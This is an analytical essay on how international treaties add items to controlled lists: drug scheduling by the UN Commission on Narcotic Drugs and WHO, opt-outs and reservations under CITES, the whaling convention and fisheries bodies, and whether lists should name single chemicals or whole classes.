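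WHO then consults its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, which has reviewed about 450 substances since 1949, according to CND Blog's *The forty-eighth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD)* (2025). The committee hears outsiders in an open session but deliberates in private. This shields its members somewhat from government pressure, but it prevents outsiders from following each member's arguments, which they can do with the Stockholm Convention's review committee. The INCB, rather than WHO, assesses precursors.

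The Commission usually votes on each substance by a show of hands. Under the 1961 convention, a simple majority of those voting yes or no is enough. The other two conventions require two-thirds of all 53 members, or 36 votes in favour. Under those two, being absent or abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting no, so 18 members can block a listing without voting against it.

Decisions under the 1971 and 1988 conventions take effect 180 days after the Secretary-General's notice, while those under the 1961 convention take effect on receipt.

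Any party can ask the Economic and Social Council to review a decision, within 90 days under the 1961 convention and 180 days under the others. The Council can confirm or reverse the decision. Under the 1961 and 1971 conventions, it can also alter the decision, and a request for review doesn't suspend a listing.

### Is a body of 53 states faster, and is it fair?

The Commission can list drugs every year, whereas the Stockholm Convention's COP meets every two years. UNODC's *Three new psychoactive substances and coca leaf under critical review* (August 2025) announced that the expert committee would consider three new drugs. The committee met in October, and the Commission listed all three the following March.

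A lawyer quoted by CND Blog said that the standard process takes several months to a year at best after someone identifies a substance, and that national laws take longer. The treaties allow provisional control in the meantime. The Commission's small membership probably explains little of its speed. It matters more that the Commission meets every year and that its decisions don't need ratification, and both could be true of a conference of all the parties.

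The Commission was originally kept small on the grounds that its members had relevant expertise and a direct interest in drug control. It had 15 members at first, and its mandate, as reproduced by UNODC, reserved the seats for important producing or manufacturing countries and those where trafficking was a serious social problem. Limiting membership is harder to defend now that listings affect patients and police almost everywhere. In March 2026, 14 EU countries held seats, over a quarter of the total, and the EU sets a common position for its members before the vote.

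States without a seat can nominate substances, comment on proposals and ask for a review, but another elected council conducts the review, and they might not have a seat on it either.

### How far can the Commission depart from medical advice?

The procedure depends on the treaty. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission can only accept or reject what WHO recommends, so it has nothing to adopt if WHO recommends no change. This gives WHO's experts something close to a veto over changes to the schedules, although they can't force a change through.

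Under the 1971 convention, the Commission can list a substance against WHO's recommendation, refuse to list it or choose a different schedule. It may weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors, but it must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, which are "determinative" under the treaty. For example, members may decide that controls would cost too much, but not that a drug is more addictive than WHO found. The INCB's scientific findings have the same status under the 1988 convention.

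China, which had a serious problem with illegal production of ketamine, an anaesthetic also used recreationally, proposed listing the drug under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. It first asked for Schedule I and then for Schedule IV, which has the mildest controls. WHO's experts advised against listing ketamine because it is often the only practical anaesthetic in hospitals that lack specialist staff and equipment. In March 2015 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed the decision.

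The Commission on Narcotic Drugs could have listed ketamine against the World Health Organization's advice if 36 members had agreed. The postponement suggests that medical advice can influence decisions even where it isn't binding, though the high voting threshold also helped keep ketamine off the list. A government can still restrict ketamine at home, as Britain does. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs' *Ketamine* (2026) reviews the British controls and the drug's legitimate uses and harms.

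The dispute over tramadol, an opioid painkiller, is similar. Egypt and several West African governments wanted international controls because of widespread misuse. In 2018 WHO's committee recommended keeping the drug under surveillance instead. It worried that controls would cut off patients in places where tramadol is the only opioid available, partly because tramadol isn't on the schedules. Both sides had evidence of harm to public health, but to different groups of people. Neither drug was among those the Commission listed in 2025 or 2026.

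### The partial opt-out

Of the three conventions, only the 1971 one lets a party opt out of part of a new listing. The party must give written notice, with its reasons, within the 180 days before the listing takes effect.

The minimum controls the party must still apply depend on the schedule. For a substance newly added to Schedule I, the party must require licences and prescriptions, follow the rules on imports and exports, send statistics to the INCB and punish violations, but it need not impose the near-total ban on use. For a substance in Schedule IV, it need only require licences, respect other countries' import bans and punish violations. If the Commission moves a substance to a stricter schedule, the party must keep at least the controls of the old one.

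According to *The Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, the negotiators turned a right of non-acceptance in an earlier draft of the treaty into this partial opt-out. The compromise makes sense for a cross-border trade, because a party that ignored a listing completely could become a source of supply for everyone else, and keeping licences and export controls greatly reduces that risk. Governments also have less reason to opt out if they still have to do most of the administrative work.

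### The cannabis vote of 2020

In 2019 WHO recommended six changes to how the conventions classify cannabis and related substances. The Commission voted on 2 December 2020 and adopted only one of them, the removal of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention. The vote was 27 to 25 with one abstention, according to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020). If one supporter had voted no, the vote would have tied and the proposal would have failed.

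The United States, India and most EU members with seats voted in favour. Russia had organised a group of countries, 15 of them with votes, to jointly oppose any change, according to *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy* by TNI, a research institute that campaigns for drug policy reform.

Cannabis had been in Schedule IV, alongside heroin, for 59 years, and UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful* notes that this generally discouraged medical use. It remains in Schedule I, so parties must limit it to medical and scientific purposes. The vote to remove it from Schedule IV did not authorise recreational sales or require any government to permit medical cannabis. The change was mostly symbolic, because governments had to ban a Schedule IV drug only if they thought a ban was the best way to protect public health.

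One of the failed recommendations shows how the different majorities can conflict. WHO wanted to move THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, from the 1971 convention to the 1961 convention. Adding it to the 1961 convention needed a simple majority, but deleting it from the 1971 convention needed 36 votes. If 30 members had voted in favour and 23 against, THC would have ended up under both conventions, with two sets of rules. The Commission's members foresaw the problem, and CND Blog describes a draft procedural decision meant to prevent it. The members then rejected the transfer.

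Six years later, at the Commission's session of 3 and 4 December 2026, Hungary's new government disavowed its predecessor's votes against two of the recommendations and acknowledged that those votes had breached the agreed EU position (*UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes Over Development*, 2026).

### The coca leaf review

Coca leaf and cocaine are both in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, although the leaf contains less than 1% cocaine. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) compares the effect of chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea to that of coffee. In June 2023 Bolivia asked WHO to review the leaf's status, and Colombia backed the request a year later. Supporters argued that the listing criminalises Indigenous traditions.

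WHO's committee agreed that traditional coca leaf chewing and coca tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks, but it recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I. According to WHO (2026), the committee was concerned about the growing cocaine market, increasing cultivation, and how easy and profitable it is to turn the leaf into cocaine.

The legal argument is about the meaning of "convertible". A substance can qualify for Schedule I either because it is harmful in the same way as a listed drug or because it is convertible into one. The coca leaf can therefore stay on the list even if it is harmless. TNI's *Coca review denouement* explains that the committee treated the leaf as convertible because people can extract cocaine from it. Jelsma and Walsh, in *Coca Chronicles*, call the committee's reading of the rule controversial. Arguably, extracting something already in the leaf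 is not the same as converting the leaf into something else.

The committee also argued that removing the leaf would weaken controls on cocaine production. This concern is reasonable, since a legal trade in leaves could give traffickers cover. But cocaine would remain in Schedule I, and the main text's rules on coca bushes would still apply.

The Commission did not vote on the question in March 2026 because WHO had proposed no change, and Bolivia had no way to force a vote. WHO nevertheless describes the Commission as having confirmed the recommendation. A committee of experts thus prevented the removal of a listing, whereas under the Rotterdam Convention a single government can block a listing from being added.

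### The votes of 2025 and 2026

New synthetic drugs have been much easier to schedule. In March 2025 the Commission added four nitazenes, a family of potent synthetic opioids, to Schedule I of the 1961 convention (CND Blog, *Plenary — Wednesday morning session*, 2025). It also listed hexahydrocannabinol, a compound related to THC (Dillon, *The 68th session of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs*, 2026). In March 2026 it added two more nitazenes and a synthetic cannabinoid, MDMB-FUBINACA. WHO had found no recognised medical use for any of the three, so nobody had to weigh patients' needs against the risk of abuse.

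The Commission's resolutions, which set out policy but do not amend the schedules, have become much more contentious. Members used to adopt them by consensus. IDPC's *The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs has fundamentally changed* (2025) argues that consensus let a small minority block agreement, and broke down when members called votes in March 2024 and March 2025. IDPC is a network of groups that want less punitive drug laws.

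In 2025 the United States called for a vote on every resolution. It objected to references to gender, WHO and the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030). According to IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), the Commission again voted on every resolution in March 2026, but China and India also called for votes, over disagreements about drug policy itself. Only Argentina consistently sided with the United States. Only those two countries voted against a resolution that referred supportively to "harm reduction", meaning measures, such as providing clean needles, that make drug use less dangerous.

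The United States also urged governments to focus on suppressing drugs, which IDPC saw as coming at the expense of health and human rights. *The 2026 drugs ‘omnibus’ resolution* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the United States stayed out of months of negotiations on the UN General Assembly's main drugs resolution, then forced a vote on it in New York on 19 November 2026. The United States continued its objections in Vienna on 3 December, when the Commission's members voted 42 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to reject its proposal to delete a reference to the development goals from their agenda.

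None of this stopped the listings of 2025 and 2026. But listing depends on governments accepting WHO's medical findings, so a major power's hostility to WHO could become a problem if it extended beyond the wording of resolutions.

Larger changes may come from a panel of 19 independent experts that the Commission set up in 2025. The panel is due to recommend reforms to the drug control system before the Commission's 2029 review. The WHO committee last met from 19 to 22 October 2026, as announced in WHO's *Forty-ninth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* (2026). The Commission would normally vote on any resulting recommendations in March 2027.

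### Does control come before medical access?

Critics say the system restricts drugs more effectively than it supplies medicines. *An Historical Analysis of the Scheduling* (2015) describes a tension since 1909 between suppressing abuse and letting essential medicines move freely. It reports that the vast majority of the world's people lack access to basic controlled medicines, such as morphine for severe pain. The listing tests contribute to this imbalance because, under the 1961 convention, a substance can qualify for Schedule I on similarity or convertibility alone, and the written criteria include medical usefulness only when WHO considers a substance for Schedule IV.

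Defenders reply that the treaties protect medical use. The 1961 convention's preamble calls narcotic drugs "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering" and says that governments must make adequate provision for them. The INCB must help ensure that supply. Defenders attribute shortages to national laws stricter than the treaties require, untrained doctors and a lack of money.

Listing alone can't explain why some hospitals go without morphine, because hospitals in rich countries use large amounts of it under the same treaty. But licences, estimates and shipment permits take trained officials, and a poor country with few such officials may find it easier to import too little than to risk breaking the rules. WHO's advice on ketamine and tramadol assumed that listing them would reduce access.

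The argument has begun to affect the Commission's politics. In March 2026, delegations cited access to medicines when they called for votes on two resolutions, and China and India tried to align themselves with African governments that had promoted the issue for years.

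## What can a state do after losing a listing vote?

A state that loses a vote on a listing can comply, leave the treaty or, where the treaty allows it, opt out of the new entry and remain bound by everything else. Wildlife, whaling and fisheries treaties generally allow opt-outs. Under the older treaties, a government only has to send a letter before a deadline, without giving reasons. Some newer fisheries treaties require reasons and let a panel examine them.

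### The CITES reservation

A state that rejects a change to CITES Appendix I or II has 90 days from the end of the meeting to send a written reservation to Switzerland, the depositary. Until the state withdraws the reservation, the other parties must treat it as a non-party for trade in that species, according to CITES's *Reservations with respect to amendments to Appendices I and II* (2019). A state can also enter reservations on particular species when it joins. The Convention on Migratory Species has the same 90-day rule, which applied to the 40 entries its parties added in March 2026, according to CMS's *Amendments to the Appendices of the Convention* (2026).

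CITES does not extend the deadline for reservations when one party enters one. Four reservations arrived late after the 2016 COP, and Switzerland proposed to accept them unless a party objected by 24 April 2017. The secretariat replied that this practice was meant for reservations that states make on joining a treaty, and that late ones would leave traders unsure which rules applied. The Standing Committee agreed with the secretariat. In guidance reproduced in CITES's *Resolutions of the Conference of the Parties* (2022), the parties now ask Switzerland to treat late reservations as invalid.

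A government can't widen an old reservation either. Japan's reservation on sei whales doesn't cover those in the North Pacific, but Japanese ships hunted them there under research permits and landed the meat. In October 2018 the Standing Committee found that these landings broke the convention, according to the CITES summary record of the meeting. Maron (2019) reported in *Why Japan stopped some of its controversial whale hunts* that the committee implicitly threatened Japan with penalties, and Japan gave up its sei whale hunts on the high seas.

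If the parties move a species from one appendix to another, existing reservations on it lapse. Japan therefore had to reserve again after the 2025 COP moved the oceanic whitetip and whale sharks to Appendix I. It did so, and also reserved on manta rays, devil rays and gulper sharks, according to a 2026 notice from Japan's trade ministry (METI), *ワシントン条約第20回締約国会議における附属書改正における留保及び決議・決定の採択結果を踏まえた国内制度の改正について*.

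### Why two objectors can trade with each other

A reservation exempts only the government that makes it from the listing. A party that has accepted an Appendix I listing still can't import the species for mainly commercial purposes, even from a country that has reserved. Article X of CITES, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, lets parties accept a non-party's documents in place of CITES permits, but only if these substantially meet the convention's requirements. A country that reserves can therefore export the species for mainly commercial purposes only to countries that are also not bound by the listing.

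Two parties that have both entered reservations on a species count as non-parties for that species, so the convention does not restrict trade in it between them. Under the US regulations in eCFR's *What happens if a country enters a reservation for a species?*, such a shipment needs no CITES document unless it passes through the territory of a party bound by the listing.

The parties recommend that governments with a reservation on an Appendix I species treat it as an Appendix II species, issue permits and report the trade. METI says Japan will follow Appendix II procedures for the whitetip, the whale shark and the rays. Japan will not control imports of gulper sharks, which are entering Appendix II for the first time.

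Whale meat is the best-known trade of this kind. Iceland and Japan both have reservations on the fin whale, and Norway and Japan both have them on the minke whale. In 2008 Japan received 80 tons of fin whale from Iceland and 5 tons of minke from Norway, the first such exports since the early 1990s, according to The Japan Times' *Iceland whaler defends fin meat export to Japan* (2008). The campaign group EIA later counted more than 9,000 tonnes of whale products exported from Iceland and Norway to Japan and the Faroe Islands since 2008. EIA's *Conservation groups confirm shipment of 1500 tonnes of endangered fin whale products* also reports that a UN monitoring centre had warned that this trade could undermine Appendix I listings.

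Ivory exporters had less success. When the parties moved the African elephant to Appendix I in 1989, Britain entered a reservation on behalf of Hong Kong, then a centre of the ivory trade, through an embassy note to the Swiss government. Several southern African countries also entered reservations. But Japan, the largest buyer, accepted the listing, which left the exporters with almost no legal market.

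### Who makes reservations?

In March 2025, 31 of the 185 parties had reservations on species in Appendix I or II, according to a count of the entries in CITES's *Reservations entered by Parties* (2025). The table shows some of the species with several reservations.

| Species | Parties with a reservation in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Common minke whale (Appendix I populations) | Iceland, Japan, Norway, Palau |
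| Fin whale | Iceland, Japan, Norway (some populations only) |
| Basking shark and whale shark | Iceland, Indonesia, Japan, Norway, South Korea |
| Mako sharks | Botswana, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Japan, Namibia, Norway, South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| Giraffe | The same countries as for mako sharks, except Japan and Norway |
| African grey parrot | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
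| Agarwood (most species) | Kuwait, Qatar, Syria, United Arab Emirates |

Japan had 25 entries, ten for whales and dolphins and 15 for sharks, seahorses and a sea cucumber. Palau had 37, but it made nearly all of them when it joined in 2004, and they covered animals such as local fruit bats and giant clams. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much trade escapes control.

Some reservations look like protests. Botswana, Eswatini, Zambia and Zimbabwe have no coastline, yet they and four neighbours entered reservations on mako sharks in 2019. The same eight countries entered reservations on giraffes, whose listing southern African governments had opposed at that year's COP.

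Other governments enter reservations to gain time. Canada entered a blanket reservation after the 2022 COP and withdrew it in March 2025, when it had completed its domestic legal steps, according to CITES's *Withdrawal of reservations* (2025). In January 2026, Indonesia entered a 24-month reservation on the zero export quotas for wedgefishes and giant guitarfishes. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' notice of the reservation, *Notification aux États signataires et adhérents* (2026), says that Indonesia needs the time to prepare and that the reservation will end automatically in December 2027.

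Few governments enter reservations after any one meeting. Swiss notices list six that did so after the 2013 COP (Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Signatory and Acceding States* (2013)) and six after the 2022 COP (Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Signatory and Acceding States* (2023)). Canada, Japan and Yemen are on both lists. About 20 or more parties usually oppose a shark listing, so most governments that lose a vote seem to accept the result.

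### The whaling moratorium

The whaling convention of 1946 keeps its catch limits, seasons and protected species in a schedule. The International Whaling Commission, on which every party has a seat, can change the schedule by three-quarters of the votes cast. A change normally takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies governments of it.

If one government objects during the first 90 days, the change is suspended for every government for another 90 days, and any other government can object in that time. If an objection arrives near the end of the second period, the others have at least 30 days to object too. The change then binds every government that has not objected.

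The extra time to object matters because whaling nations compete. A government might accept a limit if its rivals did, but reconsider if one of them refused. The drawback is that one objection can lead to others.

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, so the moratorium did not bind them. Japan and the Soviet Union together took most of the world's catch.

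The objectors then went different ways:

- **Peru** withdrew its objection within a year.
- **The Soviet Union** stopped commercial whaling in 1987. Russia still has the objection but does not use it.
- **Norway** kept its objection, paused its commercial hunt and resumed it in 1993. It still hunts minke whales lawfully as a member of the commission.
- **Japan** withdrew its objection in stages, with effect by 1988, after the United States threatened to cut its fishing rights in American waters. It went on catching whales under a clause that lets governments issue permits for scientific research.

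Iceland had voted against the moratorium, but its parliament decided by a single vote not to object. Iceland was therefore bound, and it left the commission in 1992. Ten years later it rejoined with a reservation to the moratorium, which the commission accepted by 19 votes to 18. Iceland promised not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, and resumed it in October of that year. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand declared that they did not consider the convention to be in force between themselves and Iceland.

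Iceland obtained an exemption by leaving and rejoining when it could no longer get one by objecting. If every outvoted government did this, the deadline for objections would have little effect. But the narrow vote on Iceland's return suggests that the tactic is risky, because other members may refuse to readmit a state with the exemption it wants.

A state can leave the treaty, as Japan did. In 2018 Japan asked the International Whaling Commission to allow some commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. It then announced that it would leave and resume commercial whaling outside the commission's control, as EIA's *EU right to fear possible rise in whale meat exports to Japan* describes. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. Norway has had no comparable reason to leave because it never gave up its objection to the commission's moratorium on commercial whaling.

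### The turbot dispute of 1995

Fisheries organisations adopted similar objection rules, but an objection can do more damage when states are dividing up a fixed catch. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) manages fishing beyond Canada's 200-mile zone. Under its original rules, a member had 60 days to object to a catch limit. If one did, the others had at least another 40 days to object. Members that objected were exempt from the limit, and if a majority objected, it did not bind any member.

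For 1995, NAFO set a total limit of 27,000 tonnes for turbot (Greenland halibut). It gave Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400, although Spanish and Portuguese ships had been taking most of the catch. The EU objected and set its own quota at 18,630 tonnes. If the EU had caught that much and the other fleets had caught their full shares, the total would have exceeded 42,000 tonnes, more than one and a half times the limit.

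NAFO's rules permitted the objection, so Canada had no remedy within the organisation. It changed its own regulations to allow arrests on the high seas, and on 9 March 1995 its officers fired warning shots at a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, and seized it. Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction because Canada had excluded such disputes. The two sides had already settled in April 1995, with a deal that gave the EU a larger share than NAFO had and put an independent observer on every vessel.

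Since 2017, NAFO has required a member that objects to explain why and say what it will do instead, and a panel can review the objection. The member may still be able to reject the outcome of the review and keep fishing unless somebody takes it to an international court, which is how one questioner understood the procedure in a Canadian parliamentary hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca.

### The South Pacific review panels

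The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, whose convention took effect in 2012, has stricter conditions. A member has 60 days to object and can do so only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or the law of the sea. The member must also adopt an alternative measure that is "equivalent in effect" to the one it rejects. A panel then has 45 days to judge both the grounds and the alternative.

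All three panels so far have dealt with jack mackerel. Russia brought the first case in 2013, after the commission gave it no share of that year's catch. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel issues ruling in first ever proceedings under South Pacific Ocean* (2013) announced the decision four days after the hearing. The panel found that the commission had discriminated against Russia, but it did not accept the quota Russia had set for itself, which would have been in addition to the other members' quotas. It recommended that Russia fish only from what the other members left uncaught.

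Ecuador brought the second case on 28 March 2018, seeking a larger quota. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Review Panel Findings and Recommendations* (2018), issued on 5 June, the panel rejected both of Ecuador's grounds and stressed that the commission had wide discretion in dividing the catch.

The third case, in 2023, shows how much a panel can examine in 45 days. Chile wanted a larger share, and three newcomers (Belize, the Cook Islands and Panama) wanted shares of their own. To make room, the commission voted 13 to 3 to cut every other member's percentage by about 8%. Only six members had caught significant amounts in recent years, and three of them, China, Peru and Russia, voted against the cut. The ten voting members without significant catches all supported it.

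China and Russia both objected, but China soon withdrew its objection. Russia argued that nobody could reduce its share without its consent. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) rejects this argument because it would have made the shares impossible to change. The panel found no breach of the convention and no proof that the shares themselves were discriminatory, since every reduced share had fallen by the same proportion.

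Russia won on procedural grounds. The members had negotiated for only five days over percentages meant to last ten years, and the panel knew of no earlier consultations. It found that the commission had paid too little attention to the concerns of Russia and members in a similar position, and that the hurried process amounted to unjustifiable discrimination.

Russia had raised its 2022 limit of 29,543 tonnes by 20%, in line with the increase in the total catch, to about 35,450 tonnes. Under the commission's percentages, the limit would have been roughly 32,650 tonnes. The panel settled on 33,974 tonnes, a 15% increase, which is the most that the organisation's usual rule allows in a year. The panel thought the risk of overfishing was small, partly because Russia had often left some of its quota unused.

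Three cases are too few to show that panels prevent overfishing, but none of the panels accepted the objector's own figure. That should discourage governments from claiming as much as they like, as the EU did in 1995. A panel can also tell the majority that it acted unfairly, whereas under a plain opt-out the objector has to make that claim itself.

### Do opt-outs free the states that matter most?

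Defenders of opt-outs argue that states would not accept majority votes without them, and the parties to the Rotterdam Convention, which has no opt-out, have kept their veto. Under CITES, Japan can repeatedly lose votes on sharks and remain a member because it can enter reservations on the species it cares about. It still has to apply the rest of the convention, including the listings of thousands of other species.

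The usual criticism of opt-outs is that they let the countries a rule was meant to restrain avoid being bound by it. A shark listing matters little to a country that neither catches nor buys sharks, but it matters a good deal to Japan. The 1982 whaling moratorium did not bind the two countries that killed the most whales. Counting reservations doesn't settle this criticism, because a single reservation by a major exporter or buyer may matter more than 30 by other governments.

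The later history of whaling is better evidence, and it partly supports the defenders. Commercial catches fell from more than 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s to well under 2,000 in recent years, even though four governments had objected. The moratorium caused only part of this decline. American threats did much to change Japan's position, and demand for whale meat shrank. But the vote gave the United States a common standard to enforce, and the commission could not have adopted that standard by consensus.

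Critics of opt-outs can say that Japan ended up whaling anyway, so keeping its objection would have made no difference. Defenders can answer that Norway's objection has kept it in the International Whaling Commission, where other governments can question its catches, whereas Japan gave up its objection under pressure and eventually left. The defenders' case seems somewhat stronger, although two countries are too few to settle the question.

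The harm an opt-out does depends largely on whether the objecting state needs anyone else's cooperation. An ivory exporter needed a foreign buyer, so its reservation was of little use once Japan had accepted the listing. Whale exporters could still sell because their buyer had also entered a reservation. A fishing fleet can exceed a catch limit without anyone's cooperation, and every extra tonne it takes leaves less for states that obey the limit. A plain right to object is therefore much easier to defend in a trade treaty than in one that shares out a catch.

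Treaties can also limit what a state avoids by objecting. Under the 1971 drug convention, a party that opts out must still apply minimum controls, whereas the Stockholm Convention lets a party refuse a listing entirely. CITES only recommends that parties with a reservation on an Appendix I species apply Appendix II rules to it. If that recommendation were binding, parties could still enter reservations, but they would need permits and records for the trade, including trade between two objectors. The South Pacific rules go further by requiring an objector to adopt its own measure that protects the stock equally well and to defend it before a panel.

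## Should a list name single items or whole classes?

Most treaty lists name both single items and whole classes. Naming a single item leaves little doubt about what the treaty covers, but a producer can switch to a close relative that isn't on the list. A class entry covers the relatives in advance, but it may also include harmless or untested items, and companies and customs officers may find it hard to apply.

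Brorphine, a synthetic opioid that appeared in 2019, is a typical case of listing by name. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs placed it under control in 2022, and the number of countries reporting it fell from four in 2021 to one in 2023, according to UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025). From 2024, countries reported several close relatives that the listing didn't cover. CFSRE, an American forensic research centre, suggests in its alert *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026) that the controls on brorphine sped up this diversification. The relatives took years to appear, so other causes may have contributed.

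### A class entry in the chemical weapons schedules

The first entry in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a family of chemicals that share a molecular core but vary at two positions. The first position can hold any alkyl group (a group made only of carbon and hydrogen) with up to ten carbon atoms. The second can hold any of four named alkyl groups. The version in British law, *Scheduled Toxic Chemicals and Precursors*, gives sarin as an example. The entry also covers the other members of the family, whether or not anyone has made them.

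Groups with more carbon atoms can have more possible structures. *Number of rooted ternary trees with n nodes*, a page in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the counts for one to ten carbons as 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 39, 89, 211 and 507. These add up to 879. With four choices at the second position, the entry covers 3,516 structures.

That count leaves out ring-shaped groups, which the entry also includes, and stereoisomers, which are molecules whose atoms are connected in the same way but arranged differently in space. The count depends heavily on the upper limit, and would be only 1,488 if the drafters had stopped at nine carbons.

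Companies and customs officers would find it easier to look up a registry number. The Chemical Abstracts Service gives each substance it records a CAS number, and the schedules print some of these numbers beside their examples. But a CAS number identifies one substance and doesn't describe its structure, so it can't define a family. According to an OPCW presentation, the first three entries of Schedule 1 cover more than 1.3 million possible chemicals. Only about 30,000 chemicals across all the schedules had a CAS number at the time, and the annex printed 55. A list of every existing number would have missed at least 97% of what those three entries cover.

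Registry numbers can also mislead when a chemical already has one, because its stereoisomers and mixtures containing it can have different numbers, and a version made with a rarer isotope may have none. In 2008 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board warned governments not to give the numbers any regulatory power. It later advised them to treat stereoisomers and isotopic versions of a scheduled chemical as belonging to the same schedule.

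These broad definitions place little burden on industry, because nobody makes most of the chemicals they cover. Governments declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The burden on laboratories is heavier. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* notes that detection is harder because the convention lists classes and has no complete list of relevant chemicals.

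Even a large class can leave out relevant items. The nerve agent used to poison Alexei Navalny in 2020 was not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but the convention's general ban on chemical weapons still covered it. The limits of a class matter much more in a treaty whose duties apply only to listed items.

### Groups of industrial chemicals

The Stockholm Convention defines some groups of chemicals by what their members can turn into. In 2019 the COP listed PFOA, which manufacturers used in non-stick and stain-resistant products, together with its salts and "PFOA-related compounds". These compounds are broadly substances that break down into PFOA. A company may not know whether an ingredient breaks down this way, and it can't tell from the ingredient's registry number.

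The convention's bodies have drawn up an indicative list, which gives examples of covered substances without limiting the group to them. When the COP listed long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids in 2025, it asked the secretariat to prepare a similar list, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Industry groups had told the review committee the year before that they often couldn't tell from a CAS number which substances a listing covered. They wanted more guidance, but a list of examples can only partly provide it, since a substance missing from the list may still be in the group.

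PFOA and the long-chain acids both belong to PFAS, a very large family of fluorinated chemicals. The COP has listed four groups of PFAS, in 2009, 2019, 2022 and 2025. Listing the whole family would prevent companies from replacing a listed member with an unlisted one, but governments disagree about whether the members are similar enough to list together. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in 2024 China's committee member objected even to a warning about short-chain PFAS as substitutes. He said that some of them were successful alternatives to banned chemicals, and that restricting the whole group would hurt Chinese industry and complicate ratification at home. European members replied that the warning didn't imply that all PFAS were persistent organic pollutants. The committee moved the reference to a footnote.

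Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins caused a more technical dispute. Companies sell these chemicals as mixtures of molecules with different numbers of carbon and chlorine atoms. The committee had reviewed mixtures with chains of 14 to 17 carbons and at least 45% chlorine by weight. But that percentage applies to the whole mixture, so a product below 45% can still contain molecules with the properties of a persistent organic pollutant.

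Some committee members wanted to define the listing by groups of molecules rather than by chlorine percentage. The British expert who drafted the assessment said a chlorine percentage was easier to apply in a factory, while groups of molecules were easier to monitor in the environment. China's member objected to covering more than the original proposal. Industry associations added that not all the extra molecules had been through every stage of review. This was a fair procedural point, because a broad definition adopted late in the process can bring in substances that nobody has assessed.

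The committee's compromise in 2024 kept the 45% definition but named the groups of molecules that it had found to be pollutants. After a five-year transition for producers, products below 45% could contain no more than 3% of those molecules by weight. Manufacturers would have to disclose the concentrations. They could show compliance by measuring the 14-to-17-carbon chains in their raw material, which is simpler than analysing the finished mixture.

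The parties reopened the question in Geneva in 2025. The COP's 2017 listing of short-chain chlorinated paraffins had left the longer chains on the market for another eight years. The EU said it was important to address all chlorinated paraffins, while China asked about the chemical identity, according to Allan and colleagues. China, Singapore and the United States said these chemicals were difficult to find in parts and components, and Argentina wanted help from the World Customs Organization with tariff codes. The COP adopted a listing with a detailed definition and agreed to review it at a later meeting.

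### Did class bans on opioids stop new variants?

The UN drug conventions mostly control synthetic opioids by name, while several governments have banned whole families of drugs domestically. Wang (2025) reports in *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances* that China controlled all fentanyl-related substances in 2019 and all synthetic cannabinoids in 2021. China added the nitazenes on 1 July 2025, about six months after the United Kingdom did, according to UNODC's *Announcement of class scheduling of 'nitazene' analogues* (2025). The United States temporarily controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2018, and Congress made that control permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025.

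International listing has lagged well behind the market. UNODC's *Opioids>>Emerging threats* reports at least 34 nitazenes found in 37 countries since 2019. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs added six of them in 2025 and 2026 combined. This is probably partly because WHO makes a finding on each substance under the 1961 convention, and there may be little evidence about a new drug beyond its structure.

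The Commission has also listed precursors both individually and in groups. In March 2024 it listed two fentanyl precursors by name, and China applied national controls to both in July 2025. The Commission also listed a series of closely related chemicals used to make amphetamine-type drugs. The EU later described this as a success, saying that traffickers had taken two years to find replacements, according to informal notes of the debate in CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026). The notes contain no data to support the claim.

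The evidence suggests that controlling nitazenes as a class reduced their presence but helped orphines, the family that includes brorphine, to spread. In American toxicology tests, the share of samples containing nitazenes fell after China's ban, while the share containing orphines rose (CFSRE, 2026). In Europe, all the new synthetic opioids formally notified in 2024 were nitazenes, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Almost 90 new synthetic opioids on European market since 2009*. The seven reported in 2025 also included orphines, according to the EU drugs agency's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market*.

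China's ban can't have created the orphine market, because cychlorphine, the most prominent of the new orphines, had reached American laboratories in mid-2024, a year before it. EUDA's *Initial report on cychlorphine* (2026) says only that the rise "may be linked in part" to the ban. That seems about right, since the timing fits but no study has compared the market with what would have happened without the ban. A drop in the share of nitazenes also doesn't show that fewer people died of overdoses.

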